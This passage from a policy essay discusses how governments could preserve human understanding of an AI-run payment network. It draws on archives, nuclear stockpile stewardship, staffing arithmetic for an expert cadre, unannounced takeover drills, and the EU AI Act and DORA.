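The 2009 stress test depended on experienced examiners and bank managers. The examiners knew what to ask, and the managers could answer and explain their assumptions. In the payment example, the engineers have retired, and the only answers would come from the AI systems. The 2009 examiners could also compare 19 banks and question any outlier. A government with a single payment network has nothing to compare it with, and if several networks ran on the same AI model, comparing them might reveal little.

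Supervisors also had the legal power to demand data, and Bernanke doubted that outsiders could have done the analysis without it. An AI-run network might provide better data than the banks did in 2008, because a government could require it to log every payment and code change from the first day. But Valukas's 25 million documents came from a firm run by people, who could also explain in interviews what they had been trying to do. A log of the network's actions might contain no reasons for them, or reasons that an AI system produced afterwards.

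The crisis also paused some of what investigators were examining. Lehman could not change while Valukas studied it, and banks had almost stopped making the most complicated securities. Investigators did not have to stop anything people needed every day, since cards still worked and wages were still paid. The payment network, by contrast, is both a service people cannot do without and a system nobody understands.

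Finally, government support kept the banks alive while examiners worked out what was wrong with them. Haldane puts that support, for the financial system as a whole, at more than £5 trillion by early 2009. A government could also spend heavily on a failing payment network, but money would help less if the government relied on that network to pay people.

Simplification may help an AI-run system more than any of these, because people can simplify a system before they understand it. A government could order the network to run its main services separately, change its rules less often, and drop any rule that no person can state in a page. It would need to know which services must survive, and could then study them one at a time. Regulators did much the same when they moved swaps into clearing houses without first working out how the old contracts were connected. But they relied on firms' staff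 to carry out the order, and officials could check that the trades had moved. If the AI systems themselves had to redesign the network, people would need a way to confirm that the services really were separate, for example by switching one off for an hour and seeing whether the others kept working.

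## Keeping experts and records in reserve

A government that fears losing its understanding of a payment network can pay to preserve some of it. It can store records, working examples and tools so that people can later rebuild a lost capability. It can keep a manual fallback, which lets staff run the service by hand when the automation is off. It can also keep an expert cadre, a standing group paid to practise a skill that daily operation does not need. The Ukrainian grid crews had a manual fallback, while Britain had to borrow a cadre of submarine designers from the United States.

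Each of these reserves protects against a different loss. Records and a manual fallback give a country time, but neither provides people who can explain the network and change it safely. A country can therefore spend heavily on one kind of reserve and still be vulnerable to other losses, as the American nuclear weapons programme was.

### Boxes from Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado made most of the plutonium cores, or pits, in today's American nuclear weapons. It stopped making them in 1989, after federal agents raided it. Staff boxed up its reports, laboratory notebooks and welding procedures and sent them to a vault in Denver, where people nearly forgot about them, according to *Raiders of the lost archive* (Coggeshall, 2020). A project manager from Los Alamos National Laboratory scanned some of the reports around 2000, but the laboratory resumed the work only in 2019. By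 mid-2020 staff could quickly find about a quarter of the technical reports electronically. The Department of Energy (2020) was also preserving boxes from other closed weapons plants.

The archive has already saved money. Los Alamos was planning experiments that would have cost $2.5 million when former Rocky Flats employees on its staff remembered that the plant had done them years before. The laboratory found 29 useful documents within 20 minutes. But it searched only because those employees remembered the earlier work. If they had retired, the laboratory would probably have paid to repeat the experiments.

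Even a complete archive would leave out tacit knowledge. The sociologist Harry Collins showed this in 1974 with a study of British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from published descriptions alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built one. A former manager of pit production at Los Alamos told Coggeshall that starting production from the archive was like recreating the Sistine Chapel from Leonardo's drawings. (Michelangelo painted it, so the comparison may be harsher than he intended.)

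Searching old records is now easier. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes Terrier, a chatbot that lets researchers search more than two million classified documents. The team estimated that people would need about 2,000 years to catalogue eight decades of documents, so AI models do most of the cataloguing. Terrier answers questions with results from the documents themselves, which readers can check. But readers cannot see a document that the software misread and filed under the wrong subject, a frequent problem with its older text-recognition tools. Experts could estimate how often this happens by searching for documents they already know, as long as such experts remain.

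### What thirty years of stewardship kept

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in a test since 1992. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that weapons scientists were writing down what they knew because they feared their skills were fading quickly. The government's larger response was stockpile stewardship, in which experts judge the condition of the weapons from inspections, computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. They report to the president and Congress every year on whether the weapons are still reliable, so they have to keep explaining and predicting how the weapons behave.

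This is probably the largest expert cadre in the world, though its exact size is hard to determine. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* gives a workforce of about 60,000 and a budget of $20.4 billion for 2026, but most of that money goes to refurbishing weapons and to factories and other buildings. The $3.3 billion for research, experiments and computing is a better guide to the cost of preserving understanding.

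Stewardship kept the skills it exercised. In *From Stewardship to Transformation*, a collection of essays by laboratory directors and others, Roberts (2025) concludes that the weapons complex was never renewed to design and produce new weapons at scale. The ability to make Fogbank was one of the skills that lapsed. The Department of Energy is now restarting equipment for a uranium alloy and replacing other processes that nobody has used for over 30 years. The laboratories and the department both benefit from a larger budget, so they have reason to stress what lapsed. Still, pits are expensive. In *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, Liang (2026) puts the 2027 request for plutonium work at $4.9 billion, although much of this pays for buildings and equipment that no cadre of experts could have replaced.

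Congress had tried to close the gap in 2015 by creating the Stockpile Responsiveness Program. Under the U.S. Code, the government must "continually exercise all capabilities" needed to take a weapon from concept to deployment. The law also calls for passing skills and direct experience from one generation of designers to the next, and for periodic demonstrations with prototypes and flight tests. The cost of this practice is hard to isolate because the 2027 budget groups prototyping with other work in a new $499 million line, up from $305 million. The government is also planning new warheads, and NNSA, the agency that runs the weapons complex, told Congress in 2026 that stewardship would no longer be its sole identity. This work will give designers plenty of practice, but it will also produce more nuclear weapons.

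Staffing remains a weak point. NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) notes that new staff take a long time to qualify and that experienced staff have to train them while meeting current deadlines. More than half of Los Alamos staff have worked there for less than five years. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) found that the agency had collected estimates of its scientific workforce needs for the next 20 years but had not fully assessed the cost of meeting them. The 2027 budget request would also cut funding for the agency's academic programmes from $100 million to zero for a year.

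### Four ways of staying in practice

American grid operators have to rehearse restarting the grid after a total blackout. North American Electric Reliability Corporation rules require them to train control-room staff in restoration every year and to test each plant that can start without outside power at least once every three years. Regional coordinators run two restoration drills a year. Most drills are simulations, which can miss a danger that affects every plant at once. When a freeze nearly brought down the Texas grid in February 2021, more than half of the 28 generating units reserved for restarting it had outages or other trouble at some point. These units depended on equipment and fuel supplies exposed to the same cold.

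In the late 1990s, the US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. The Navy resumed training ships' navigators in it in 2011, and the academy resumed teaching it in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam satellite signals. The revival was easy because merchant officers still had to learn the method for their licences, the textbooks still existed, and the stars move predictably. But midshipmen got only about three hours of lessons, enough to learn roughly how the method works. A navigator who had to rely on it in wartime would need regular practice at sea.

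Since 2019, American airlines have been legally required to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand at low speed, along instrument routes, and without reliable airspeed readings. The last exercise involves some of the thinking that Casner's pilots found hard, because pilots have to work out what the aircraft is doing from the engines' power and the angle of the nose. Regulators know less about what happens on ordinary flights. In 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the Federal Aviation Administration was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew manually.

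Carpenters at the Ise shrine in Japan practise their craft by putting up new main buildings beside the old ones about every 20 years. The rebuilding began in 690. The most recent, in 2013, reportedly cost around ¥55 billion, and preparations for 2033 have begun. A carpenter can take part as an apprentice, again in middle age, and perhaps a third time as a supervisor. The old building stands during the work, so builders can compare it with the new one as well as ask older colleagues. The cycle broke during the civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, when neither main sanctuary was rebuilt on schedule for more than 120 years. No carpenter from the last rebuilding was alive to help with the next, and the new buildings may have differed from the old in ways that nobody could then detect.

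### The size of a cadre

Suppose the payment network has 20 main parts and the government wants three people who understand each, so it needs a team of at least 60. Training takes three years, and one person in ten leaves each year, including trainees. A team of 60 then loses six qualified members a year. Only 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 73 per cent, of recruits stay long enough to qualify, so the government must hire 6 / 0.729, or about 8.2, people a year to replace them. If it hires nine a year, it will eventually have about 66 qualified members and 24 trainees.

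At $200,000 a person, including overheads, these 90 people cost $18 million a year. A system for them to practise on might cost another $10 million. The table shows the same calculation for longer training and faster departures.

| Training time | Share leaving each year | Recruits a year | Total staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10% | 9 | 90 | $28 million |
| 5 years | 10% | 11 | 110 | $32 million |
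| 3 years | 20% | 24 | 120 | $34 million |
| 5 years | 20% | 37 | 185 | $47 million |

These salaries and departure rates are assumptions. Spread over 20 million payments a day, the cheapest version costs about 0.4 cents a payment and the most expensive about 0.6 cents. If only one bank paid for such a team, it would still be at a disadvantage, because its rivals could undercut it and its managers would see 90 people who weren't needed for the daily service. A levy on every payment would remove the disadvantage within a country, though not against foreign competitors.

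Cutting a cadre's recruitment reduces the number of qualified members only years later. If a finance minister stopped recruitment for three years to save money, that number would stay at 66 during the freeze, because earlier trainees would keep qualifying. It would then fall to about 48 over the next three years, even if recruitment resumed immediately after the freeze. The minister might have left office before anyone noticed the shortage.

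### A reserve for the payment network

The cadre needs a system of its own, such as a simple payment system for wages, pensions and deliveries to food shops. The members should write it themselves, and it should run without the AI model behind the main network. It should carry real payments for one district every day, which keeps the staff busy and exposes them to faults that real customers cause and no instructor would think of. In Roberts, the director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory proposes something similar for weapons factories, with small plants that normally develop new methods and can switch to production when demand rises.

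| What people practise | On what system | How often | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and repairing faults | The reserve system | Daily | Payments resume within an hour, without AI help |
| Predicting the effect of a rule change | The main network, in one town | Monthly | The prediction matches the banks' own records |
| Taking over a region's essential payments | The reserve system | Four times a year in each region, without warning | Wages and food deliveries continue for a day |
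| Settling accounts on paper | Forms at each bank | Yearly | Each clerk processes 400 payments in a day |
| Rebuilding the reserve system from its records | Empty computers | Every five years | The new copy gives the same results on past payments |

The rebuilding team should include recruits who have never seen it done, and they should first work from the records alone. Wherever they get stuck, the records are missing something that an older member can explain and write down. At a departure rate of one in ten, about 59 per cent of the members would remain from the previous rebuilding.

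Outside examiners should choose the region, the day and the staff for each takeover, because a team that knows the date can prepare specially for it, and the drill then won't show how it would cope without warning. To be 95 per cent confident that a takeover works at least 19 times in 20, examiners need 59 successes in a row, since 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 0.05. Fifteen regions holding four drills a year each would provide 60. But a region can borrow staff from its neighbours during a drill, which it could not do in a national failure, so the government would have to try larger takeovers too, perhaps on a public holiday, when there are fewer payments.

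A cadre's knowledge can also go out of date, because the AI systems revise the main network every night, whereas stars and wooden shrines change little between lessons. Members who spend their days on the reserve system could replace the main network for essential payments but could not redirect it. The monthly predictions help to measure this gap. If the members were right about nine rule changes in ten one year and five in ten the next, the government would know that their understanding was slipping while there was still time to hire more people or slow the changes.

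### What laws and proposals ask for

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to preserve human understanding. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that overseers can understand each system's capacities and limitations, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, overrule its output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

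These requirements fall well short of a reserve, because an overseer can meet them without being able to run the service once the system has stopped, and neither article requires an organisation to rehearse doing so. The Act may not even cover the payment network's fraud rules. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, and its entry on critical infrastructure names traffic, water, gas, heating, electricity and digital infrastructure, but not payments.

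A separate European law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied to banks and payment firms since January 2025. They must test their continuity plans for computer failures at least once a year and plan how to leave a supplier that a critical function depends on. These rules could support a reserve of experts and records, but a firm can comply by switching from one automated system to another.

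Recent proposals mostly limit what AI does and don't specify who could work without it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest legal requirements for human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in some fields, and taxes on AI revenue. Acemoglu and colleagues propose a moratorium that would also restrict AI. The closest proposal to a manual fallback came in October 2025, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged companies to plan how they would operate without their computers, with pen and paper if necessary. The advice was meant for cyberattacks, but the same plan would help a company that had to switch off an AI system. None of these proposals sets a number of people to keep in practice or a test they would have to pass.

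Reserve experts can understand a system and still lack the authority to act, as the Federal Reserve did with Lehman Brothers. A law could let the cadre's officer on duty move one region to the reserve system for a day without asking a minister. The cadre would then practise using this authority, as well as its skills, in every unannounced drill. The power could be abused, because whoever can take over a region's payments can also stop them. The law could require two officers from different agencies to approve each takeover, end it after a day unless a minister renewed it, and require a public record of every use.
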